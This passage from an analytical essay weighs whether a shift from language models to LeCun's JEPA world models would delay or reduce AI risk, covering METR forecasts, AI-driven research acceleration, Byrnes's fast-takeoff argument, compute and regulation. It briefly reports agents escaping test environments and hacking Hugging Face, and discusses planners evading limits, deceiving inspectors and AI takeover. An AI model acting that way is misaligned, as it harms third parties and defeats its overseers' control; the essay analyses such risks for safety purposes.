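LeCun's positive evidence is still the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Gamble explains part of the difficulty with robots. The dominant method trains a model to turn what the robot sees directly into motor commands. The best training data come from people operating robots remotely, so the supply depends on the number of robots and the hours skilled operators can work. What a model learns on one robot arm also transfers poorly to another. Language models had the internet to learn from and faced neither problem.

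The gap in robotics could reflect a shortage of data as much as a flaw in the architecture. The company Generalist has already trained robots on roughly 500,000 hours of recordings from devices that people wore while doing everyday tasks. If robots trained this way remain clumsy, LeCun's case will be stronger. The gap also matters less for some dangers than for others. An AI system would need robots, or people willing to help, to run a power station, but it could design a better AI system without being able to handle objects.

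LeCun seems to have judged the pace of progress less well than its limits. In July 2025 he told Thompson that language models were increasing in power, "but not by huge amounts". Between March 2025 and November 2026, METR's estimates of the time horizon rose from about one hour to as many as 27 hours, which is a huge increase even if the change to harder tasks makes the comparison inexact.

Many researchers nevertheless share his doubt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of these, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The report came out in March 2025, before most of the progress described above. The survey is also very little help in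 estimating how long a delay would last, because a researcher who thought one more invention would be enough, and expected it within a year, could have given the same answer as one who expected to wait fifty years.

### Language models in AI research

LeCun's exception for mathematics and code covers most of AI research. So a language model that never reaches human level could still write the software, run the experiments and check the algebra for people looking for its successor. Shapira expects something like this. He told Byrnes that AI systems lacking some of the brain's abilities might work out how to build those abilities and set off a feedback loop.

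METR's capability tests suggest that the models have many of the necessary skills. The models' time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and on coding and optimisation tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. But doing well on test tasks isn't the same as speeding up real research.

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI did, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Claude "leads" work when it completes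 most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but Claude did none of it with full autonomy.

Using a company's own model to judge how much of the work that model does is convenient but not ideal. The model's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else went on at the old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

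METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and reports that METR saw internal measurements and interviewed staff.

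Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz, who finds the conclusion alarming and unsurprising, accepts that someone who looked only at the public models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only if one includes the models that Anthropic keeps for internal use.

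The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, gave great weight to METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best ones but no AI. Three months earlier, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

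They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

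"Research taste" is the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

The agreement between the methods is limited support, because much of the evidence comes from one company over a short period. METR's report was also the largest single influence on the authors. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now believe has happened. That is a good reason to take the new evidence seriously and to be careful with a model that did not predict it.

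OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a slower schedule. OpenAI said it had built the equivalent of a research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

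### How much could they speed up the search?

These measurements all concern work on language models. The search for a different architecture may depend more on judgement, which METR found to be a weakness of the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its employees considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of judgement is hard to train because no computer can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

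In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will end in superintelligence.

METR's finding is hard to reconcile with the forecast for 2027. In the median run of the AI Futures Project's adjusted model, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. A typical researcher would probably come up with at least one useful test. Either the models' taste varies greatly from task to task, or the forecast starts from too high a level.

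OpenAI's results on its own work are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in inference (running a model after training). These failures were in programming, where LeCun thinks language models are strong, so the distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks can't fully explain the uneven results.

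*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such internal figures with extrapolations from METR's tests. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times what Google found. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if performance on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would lag the tests by about a year and a half. That would hardly change the overall outlook. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the forecasts between June and October, so the lag may be much longer.

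Byrnes's more fundamental objection is that language models can't keep building new concepts on earlier ones. He also warned Shapira against generalising from their success at coding, because AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised data and training exercises, much of it aimed at coding. If the next kind of AI requires a long chain of new ideas, his argument implies that language models won't find it by themselves. They could still shorten the months of programming and testing between one human idea and the next.

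To use invented numbers, suppose the successor needs ten more years of research at the old pace. If language models made all of that research 1.7 times as fast, it would take just under six years. If they tripled the speed of half the work but didn't speed up the other half, it would take about six years and eight months. Even if they did the first half instantly, the other half would still take five years.

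So if much of the remaining work is slow and conceptual, much of the delay would remain. But LeCun thinks he already has the central idea, in JEPA. If he is right, more of the remaining work is likely to be programming and experiments, which language models can speed up.

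## Whether extra time lowers the risk

Suppose LeCun is right about language models, and dangerous AI arrives ten or twenty years later than it otherwise would. The delay lowers the total risk only if people use it to make the later systems safer. They can do some of that work at any time, such as writing laws or training researchers. But much of safety engineering consists of testing the system itself, which people can't do until it exists. So the length of the delay may matter less than how long people can study early versions of the new system before it becomes dangerous. LeCun expects that period to be long, while Byrnes expects it to last two years at most.

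### What people could do with the time

Byrnes is far more pessimistic than LeCun, but he wants the extra time too. In his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he wrote that human-level AI should come later if possible, because researchers are making progress on alignment but are "nowhere near ready".

Some governments have started to pay for this kind of research. Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit called LawZero in 2025 to build advanced AI that people can trust. It has received CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio also wants treaties and institutions that would restrain AI much as they restrain nuclear arms, but these take a long time to build. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb, and at that pace even a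 twenty-year delay would be too short.

LeCun puts more weight on experience with the rat-level and cat-level machines he expects to come first. He told Thompson that human-level AI "is not going to be an event". In his view, engineers will settle on a safe basic design and then work out the details, as they did over decades with jet engines.

He also thinks safety and ability will improve together. In Seoul, as Nam reported, he asked how anyone could make sure a system would act safely if it couldn't predict the consequences of its actions. On this view, researchers who improve a machine's world model are also doing safety work.

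Convolutional neural networks took over image recognition in 2013, and within a few years carmakers were using them for automatic emergency braking (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). Europe has since made such systems compulsory, and LeCun says they have cut frontal collisions there by 40%. That safety gain came from improving AI rather than holding it back. But emergency braking is a single task, and its effect is easy to measure by counting crashes.

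It is less clear what researchers would learn from a cat-level machine. They could test whether guardrails stop a robot from knocking over a toddler, but not whether a machine that understands its overseers, and could deceive them, would still stay within its limits, because a cat-level machine wouldn't understand what an inspection is.

The cat-level machine that LeCun's argument needs may also never exist. His design would attach a planner with the foresight of a cat to a language model that knows chemistry and writes software, and the result would be much stranger and more capable than a cat. Companies would probably connect the two as soon as it was profitable.

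### The comparison with jet engines

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, the safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) drew on their experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight control to analyse how the approach used for those systems might support AI companies' safety frameworks. Whether this approach can work for human-level AI depends partly on whether people can survive failures and learn from them.

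*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the investigation of incidents and near misses among the basic methods of reliability engineering. One AI near miss came in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that the agents' test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". If companies fix these environments, they will be learning from a failure much as airlines do, which supports his view.

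Nobody could learn from a permanent loss of control in this way. But engineers sometimes build things that have to work the first time. Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, describes a case from the engineering firm where he used to work. His colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test for heat, vacuum and radiation but couldn't rehearse the flight, and the component worked perfectly.

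LeCun could cite this case himself, but Byrnes attributes the success to what the engineers knew. They knew exactly what the device had to do and in what conditions, and they had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts, which they checked against large amounts of test data. He thinks researchers have nothing comparable for human-level AI. An engineer can specify how often a sensor must report a measurement and how large the error may be, but nobody in 1994 could have written a specification for Jeff Bezos, because much of what made Amazon valuable was business that no one had yet imagined. An AI system that could found such a company would be just as hard to specify.

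If progress is gradual, engineers might not need to get everything right the first time. They could test each system, fix it and then build a slightly stronger one. Byrnes answers that no safe test resembles a world with millions of extremely capable AI systems that are able to take over. He compares this to the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, where it wouldn't help much to test a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one two-tenths as powerful, and so on.

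This comparison is a little unfair to LeCun, because small tests are useful if a good theory connects them to the large case. But alignment doesn't have such a theory yet, so trial and error with weaker machines would not be enough by itself.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested another way to cope with unreliable AI, which is to combine many AI systems. Developers will have a data centre full of them, and engineers know how to build reliable systems out of unreliable parts. This works well if the parts fail independently, but copies of one model are likely to share its faults.

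Unlike a jet engine, a planner may also find ways around its limits as it searches for the best plan. LeCun said the agents in the recent incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", meaning that they hadn't rebelled. He may well be right, but people who worry about planners expect a system to get around its limits while doing the task it was given.

Byrnes doubts that a longer list of rules would solve this, because a clever system that follows only the letter of the rules will find loopholes in any list. If designers knew how to make a system follow the spirit of the rules, one rule against doing bad things would be enough. Computer security may be a closer comparison than aviation, because attackers adapt to each new defence, and decades of work have not made break-ins rare.

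AI is also regulated very differently from aircraft. Thompson told LeCun that Boeing has to satisfy "a million specs" before it builds a new engine, and that a pilot will empty a plane because of extra moisture on the windshield. LeCun's examples of AI that already needs official approval are medical and driving systems, which each have a particular use. Regulators can test a program that reads scans by comparing its results with known diagnoses. A human-level planner would have no single use, so it isn't obvious what they would test. LeCun's claim that chatbots do too little harm to need such approval dates from a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

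### A new method that arrives suddenly

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts "foom", slang for a very fast rise from unimpressive to superhuman AI, because he thinks the next kind of AI will learn the way the brain does.

Byrnes starts from the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system repeated a hundred million times. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome, yet people have invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack.

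Language models are useful early in their development because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes therefore thinks that most of the research would come before the system could do anything that language models can't, and that few people would notice the work until then.

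He guesses that getting from the first impressive version to a superhuman one would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions of person-years for the same step. He thinks the step would take two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run passing both points in the same week.

He also expects the new method to need very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, using about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. Researchers with about ten better chips might do it in a couple of weeks.

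Byrnes thought in 2025 that the new method would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. If it took 20, people would have no impressive version of the dangerous system to study for at least 18 of them. They might never see a version in commercial use before the superhuman one. He thinks a deliberate effort to go slowly would realistically add months rather than years.

These numbers are mostly intuition, as Byrnes more or less admits. One objection is that if a much better method existed, somebody would already have found it, given the money at stake. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. To show that some important ideas are hard to find, he also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was then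 still unsolved despite a $1 million prize.

The suitcase example doesn't help him much, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on suitcases. The brain is better evidence. It shows that a far more efficient way of learning is possible, though not that the method is simple or that researchers will find it all at once. A critic pointed out that several rivals to the transformer, the standard design behind language models, perform about as well as it does but not much better, and concluded that progress comes mainly from scale. But people have trained these rivals on much the same task, predicting text, and that task could be what limits them all.

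A better objection is that a new method would have commercial value at every step. A commenter called Ryan, who argued this in the most detail, expects incomplete versions to come first and companies to combine them with language models, so progress could look fairly continuous. The early versions would also be inefficient, so Ryan expects somebody with a much larger cluster to use the method to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming card.

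Another commenter added that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's method may consist of, say, twenty separate inventions. Researchers who had found only a few of them might already have a weak or very expensive human-level system, with a lot of work left to do.

Byrnes replied that language models are already so good that hardly anyone would care about a partial version unless it could do something they couldn't. He also doubts that companies could speed things up by adding imitation, because a person who automatically repeated whatever she heard would learn less than one who stopped to ask what it meant. He doesn't expect much from attaching pieces of the brain's design to language models either, because developers already know about the useful ones.

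Ryan wasn't persuaded, and thought people learn a great deal by imitation. Go provides some evidence for both sides. Ryan cited a version of AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, that went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best in roughly 25 hours of training. But Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the range of human skill.

Byrnes's reply is much weaker for robots than for office software. Language models are poor at physical tasks, so a robot that understood the physical world as well as a rat does might sell well. Byrnes allows that an early version of the new AI could make money in robotics. LeCun's approach is also well known and well funded, and he wants to use it in factories. If it works, people will probably see useful, limited versions of it for some years before it becomes dangerous.

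That would still be much shorter than the decades he says made jet engines safe. A method can also spread quickly once it works. He told Manyika that within eighteen months of the first papers on deep learning for speech, basically every speech recognition system on mobile phones was using a neural network. Fast adoption would leave regulators as little time as a fast rise in ability would, though the two are different.

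### More computing power in the meantime

A delay also gives chipmakers more time to make computing cheaper. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that about $200,000 would buy as much computing as a human brain perhaps does in a lifetime, and expected the price to fall to around $30,000 in five years. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be about $4,500 after ten years and $100 after twenty.

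Cheap computing makes the discovery of the brain's method more likely, because more people can afford to experiment. It could also make the discovery more dangerous. If researchers had found the method in 1990, they might have waited decades for computers fast enough to exploit it, and would have watched it improve slowly. If they find it in 2045, they could immediately run it on a huge stock of existing chips. Byrnes expects that stock to be enough for hundreds of millions of human-level AI systems working at human speed.

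One of Ryan's reasons for expecting a slower rise is that early, inefficient versions of the method would run short of computing power, and progress would then depend on how fast companies could obtain more. The data centres that companies build during the delay make such a shortage less likely, which weakens this reason.

The stock of chips may grow more slowly if investors lose interest. But the existing data centres would remain, and a crash would make them cheap to rent.

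Byrnes thinks that if training needs so little computing power, tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it, and government rules that apply only to enormous training runs would miss most of them. This conclusion depends heavily on his claim about the gaming card. If the first dangerous version needs a large data centre, as Ryan expects, governments will have far fewer groups to watch.

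### Public attention

The delay would do little good if people stopped worrying about AI. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with a sceptical machine-learning pioneer, Cerf (2026) writes that alarm about AI became the dominant discourse "in just a few weeks". The attack by OpenAI's agents and the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic came shortly before. Concern that grows so fast in response to current systems might also fade quickly if those systems stopped improving.

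Byrnes thinks campaigners depend too much on the fear of language models. But he imagines them replying that people have warned about future AI in general terms since Alan Turing, and that hardly anyone listened until the warnings were about systems they could see. He doesn't have much of an answer. If the campaigners are right, a stall in language models could make people stop listening again just as researchers were working on something more dangerous. The forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study who had been reassured by people's attention to the risk would then have reason to worry again.

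Attention to AI risk might not disappear if language models stopped improving, since they could still hack companies. Laws and institutes also tend to outlast the alarm that led to them.

A less obvious danger is that people might think replacing language models would remove the risk. Byrnes complains that researchers who want to replace them often present their work as a contribution to safety, and can tell worried campaigners that they don't like language models either. He thinks most of these researchers are sincere but wrong. LeCun similarly describes his own design as "safe by construction", though that could still be true.

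### Which safety work would carry over

More years of safety research help only if the results apply to the system that eventually arrives. Some of today's work depends on how language models operate, and some would apply to almost any AI.

| Kind of work | Current example | Would it carry over to a new architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | Developers can read the working that a model writes before it answers | Probably not, if the system plans in abstract summaries instead of words |
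| Training on human feedback | People rate a language model's answers, and training makes the better ones more likely | Partly: the ratings might help train an objective or a guardrail |
| Model constitutions | Anthropic has written one for Claude | The text would, but perhaps not the method of training a model to follow it |
| Evaluation | METR measures how long a task AI models can complete | Mostly |
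| Security | AI companies can repair the test environments that their agents escaped from | Mostly |
| Incident reporting | Accounts of the Hugging Face attack let outsiders discuss what went wrong | Yes |
| Law | European rules require automatic emergency braking in cars | Yes, if the law covers what a product does and not how it works |

Human feedback is a mixed case because LeCun hasn't settled how to produce his guardrails. He told Thompson that engineers would have to "design or train" them. If they train guardrails on human judgements, they may run into a problem with language models that he and Manyika discussed. Experts can supply good answers to common questions, but training always leaves out many unusual ones, and the model may answer those with nonsense. A guardrail with the same weakness would be most likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, where people would need it most.

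Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to keep learning while it works, which would make it harder to evaluate. Such a system might lack a dangerous skill when tested and pick it up a month later, so testers would have to keep testing it for as long as it was in use.

If LeCun is right, much current safety research is about the wrong kind of system. Byrnes estimated that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance treat language models as being on a smooth path to superhuman AI. He once opened the Alignment Forum, a website for this research, at a random moment and scrolled past twenty posts before finding one that didn't depend on language models in some way. Ten more years of the same work would probably help less than ten years of research on several possible designs, which is why Byrnes studies the brain. LeCun's design is public, so researchers can start looking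 for its weaknesses before anyone has built a powerful version.

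## Who would build the later systems, and under which rules

Rival companies can study LeCun's design as easily as safety researchers can. A change of architecture could change who builds the first dangerous system. The conditional risk in the formula depends partly on who that is, so the change could affect safety even if it caused no delay. It could also affect which laws apply, because lawmakers wrote some of today's AI rules with language models in mind.

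### AMI Labs

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris and started work around the beginning of 2026. Its 10 March statement, *Official launch* (2026), says the company aims to build AI that understands the world, has a lasting memory, can reason and plan, and is "controllable and safe". The company had just raised $1.03 billion. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that the deal valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money.

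Alexandre LeBrun, a co-founder of the healthcare company Nabla, is the chief executive of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). Cathay Capital, one of AMI's lead investors, names Michael Rabbat as head of world models in *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026). Rabbat worked with LeCun at Meta on V-JEPA 2, a family of video models that Meta released in 2025.

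Products will take longer. LeBrun expected to need "about one year" to get the first things AMI could use in a product (Becher, *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, 2026). In June, AMI had roughly a dozen staff and nothing to sell (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). In September, Rabbat told a conference that AMI was still in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing its product plans (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026, summarizing a TechCrunch report).

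The company does publish research. Becher describes a plan to release papers and open-source tools while selling licences for products. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, August 2026) presents a simpler way of training a JEPA on video. Three of its seven authors, including LeCun, list AMI as an affiliation, and the code and models are free to download. On the same data, the method matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with between a fifth and a twentieth of the computing power. However, the model only turns video into abstract summaries and doesn't choose actions. Most of the experiments also used a fairly small set of clips.

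### The other builders

World Labs, which the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, is further along commercially. In September it introduced Atlas, a model that can turn text into pictures, produce up to a minute of video and reconstruct a real place in three dimensions from a few photographs. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the company trained the model from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. So developers can build a world model without abandoning language. Atlas also generates the kind of detail that LeCun thinks a machine should ignore.

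Google DeepMind makes Genie 3, and its parent company also owns Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis. *From Words to Worlds* (Shimel, 2026) lists both among the builders of world models, along with Meta, Runway, Wayve and several smaller companies. Nvidia's Cosmos platform lets other companies build world models for their robots and vehicles. Nvidia has also invested in AMI, and it sells the chips that language models run on, so it should do well whichever architecture succeeds.

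David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, then left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants to build AI that learns by trial and error instead of from human writing. His plan is closer to the AlphaZero-like system that Byrnes fears than anything at AMI is.

### How much computing power world models have needed

If world models still take little compute to train, small groups will be able to build them. The published ones have taken very little by the standards of language models. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a small planner on a single graphics chip (GPU) in a few hours. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), from researchers at Apple, estimates the compute used to train V-JEPA 2. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

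| Model | Parameters | Computing power for training |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 15 million | A few hours on one GPU |
| V-JEPA 2, smallest | 300 million | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 9,800 GPU-hours |
| V-JEPA 2, middle | 630 million | 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 14,377 GPU-hours |
| V-JEPA 2, largest | 1 billion | 5.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 18,708 GPU-hours |

At $2 for an hour on a GPU, the largest would cost about $37,000 to train, which a university department could afford.

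These estimates assume short, low-resolution clips, and the compute needed rises quickly with longer, higher-resolution ones. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), using such clips throughout training would take about 60 GPU-years for the largest model. This is 28 times the figure in the table, or roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP if each GPU works at the same rate. Meta's researchers avoided most of this compute by starting with short, low-resolution clips and switching to longer, higher-resolution ones near the end, which made training up to eight times faster.

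None of this shows that a human-level world model would need little compute. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train in 2019, roughly the same as the smallest V-JEPA 2. GPT-4 took about ten thousand times as much four years later. Today's JEPA planners push blocks around and move robot arms, and estimating the compute for a human-level system from them might be as mistaken as estimating GPT-4's from GPT-2's. Still, improvements like LeVJEPA's keep reducing the compute required. Nobody knows how much a human-level system would need, and the published results are compatible with both Byrnes's guess of a single gaming card and a guess of the world's largest data centre.

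Planners also need computing power after training, because they search through possible actions every time they act. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the version of V-JEPA 2 that controls a robot arm takes about 16 seconds to choose each action, while a comparable system that generates pixels takes about four minutes. Sixteen seconds is too slow for most factory work. If better planning requires much more search, a small group might be able to train a powerful planner but not run many copies of it.

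### Would today's leaders take over the new method?

Today's language model companies could start building these systems without much difficulty. Meta already has V-JEPA 2, and the Apple researchers have worked out a cheaper way to train similar models. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) describes six models that join V-JEPA's video component to the open language models Llama and Qwen, so a company with a good language model can attach part of LeCun's architecture to it without waiting for AMI. If the new method eventually needs enormous computing power, the companies that own the data centres will have a large advantage, and the change of architecture will mostly affect when the risk arrives.

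The early history of deep learning suggests that large companies can also buy technology they didn't invent. Neural networks broke through in image recognition in 2012. By early 2014, Google had bought both Hinton's start-up and DeepMind, and Facebook had hired LeCun.

The transformer is a less clear example. Google researchers published it in 2017, but OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to build ChatGPT before Google released a comparable product, even though Google had the chips and the staff. But OpenAI needed billions of dollars from Microsoft. AMI may also come to depend on large companies, since Nvidia and Samsung are already investors and LeCun has suggested that Meta might be one of its first customers, according to Becher. A newcomer that depends on a large company for chips and money isn't an entirely separate builder.

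The case for smaller groups is strongest while the models stay small. In October, *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) improved on LeWorldModel, which had come out only seven months earlier. Four researchers at universities in the United States, Switzerland and Canada built the new model, which has about 17 million parameters. Its average success rate across ten simulated tasks was 93.5%, compared with 50.9% for the earlier planner. One of the four had also worked on LeWorldModel, but outsiders could have done the same with the published method.

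Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures, which has backed several world-model companies, told Fortune (2026) that he expects "many different types of models with many different philosophies and architectures". If he is right, the established laboratories could still lead in each type, but a government would have to monitor development in more places at once.

### Why the number of builders matters

Suppose that each builder of a dangerous kind of system has a 2% chance of making a catastrophic mistake, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% with five builders and about 64% with fifty. Agreements are also less likely to hold with more builders. If each builder is independently 90% likely to keep a promise to go slowly, the chance that all of them keep it is 59% with five builders and about 0.5% with fifty.

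These numbers are invented, and assuming independence overstates the larger group's risk, because builders learn from each other's accidents. Fifty systems of similar strength might also keep one another in check, whereas a single system far ahead of the rest would face no opposition. But the other 49 would have to be well behaved and able to stop the bad one, even though an attacker often needs only one weakness.

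It also matters how careful each builder is. The leading laboratories have safety teams, published policies and contacts in government, which a company with a dozen staff can hardly match. But LeCun told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and the attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for this. Until AMI has a product, it is hard to judge whether it would do better.

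### LeCun's case for openness

LeCun thinks the greater danger is that too few companies will control AI. He is chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which plans a large open model that many countries could train together. Each participant would train a copy on its own computers and send only the resulting parameters to a central server, which would average them, so nobody would have to share their data. The Next Web reports that he backs the project because Meta has stepped back from its open Llama models, leaving the West without a credible open platform, and because a political decision could cut off access to Chinese open models overnight. He also doubts that any American or Chinese laboratory will ever fully serve a country like India, which has 22 official languages.

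These are good reasons to want more than a handful of suppliers, but they are about culture and political independence. LeCun endorsed a separate argument about safety in 2023, when he signed a statement, organised by Mozilla, that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Open software has often worked this way, because outsiders find faults that the original programmers missed and everyone can install the fix.

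With most open software, such as a web browser, nearly every user wants the repaired version when someone finds a security flaw. But if an open model's fault is that it will help with an attack, the people most likely to exploit it will keep the old version, and nobody can recall the copies. LeCun's guardrails would be especially exposed, because a person who has the code for a planner can delete the part that imposes its limits. This hardly matters for a model that labels videos, but for a planner that matches people at everything, it could matter more than all the faults that outsiders find.

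AMI publishes its methods, which spreads the capability, but says very little about its products, which regulators would most like to know about. This compromise may not help much. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even some partners and suppliers of world-model companies don't know exactly what they are working on. The secrecy is probably just commercial caution, and LeCun could reasonably reply that there is nothing dangerous to disclose yet.

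### The limits in European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers must document these models and give information to the businesses that build on them. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

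In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which AI models count as general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training the largest V-JEPA 2 model took about 1/19 of that compute, and about 1/1,900 of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

A more powerful JEPA could pass the first test and still fail the second. LeCun has said that JEPA "is not generative AI", Tech Times reported. It predicts abstract summaries, and a planner built on it produces actions. The Commission's guidelines don't count a model trained only to simulate weather or other physical systems as general-purpose, however much computing power its training used.

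But the Act's own definition depends on generality, and the Commission accepts that a model could exceptionally qualify without meeting both tests in the rule of thumb. LeCun told Gamble that AMI is building "generic foundation models" for "any situation where you need an intelligent system to run something physical". The Commission's lawyers could quote this as evidence of generality, though AMI's would probably reply that running many kinds of machine is still one kind of task. If the Commission won, it could also designate a model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and how many businesses use it.

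California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers "frontier" models, regardless of whether they work with language or images. A frontier model is broadly trained, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks, and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release a new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Training the largest V-JEPA 2 model took less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power that would bring it under this law, and a company without a product has no revenue, so it would not have the heaviest duties.

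Both laws count only the computing power used in training, so a planner could use a huge amount to search for its next action without getting closer to either threshold.

### A controller for a factory

Suppose a company sells a JEPA controller for a robot arm that packs boxes beside human workers. Training the controller took 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and it can't generate text or images. The rules for general-purpose models almost certainly don't apply, and neither does SB 53.

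The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, requires a robot's maker to show that the robot is safe. An outside body must also check safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A controller that keeps learning on the job needs this check if it is what stops the robot's arm from hitting someone. If the controller stopped learning before it left the laboratory, the maker might argue that the phrase doesn't apply.

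Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the outside check would also make the controller a "high-risk" system, which must have risk management, records of its operation and effective human oversight. The EU has since been revising when these duties begin and how they fit with product law, so the details for machinery may change.

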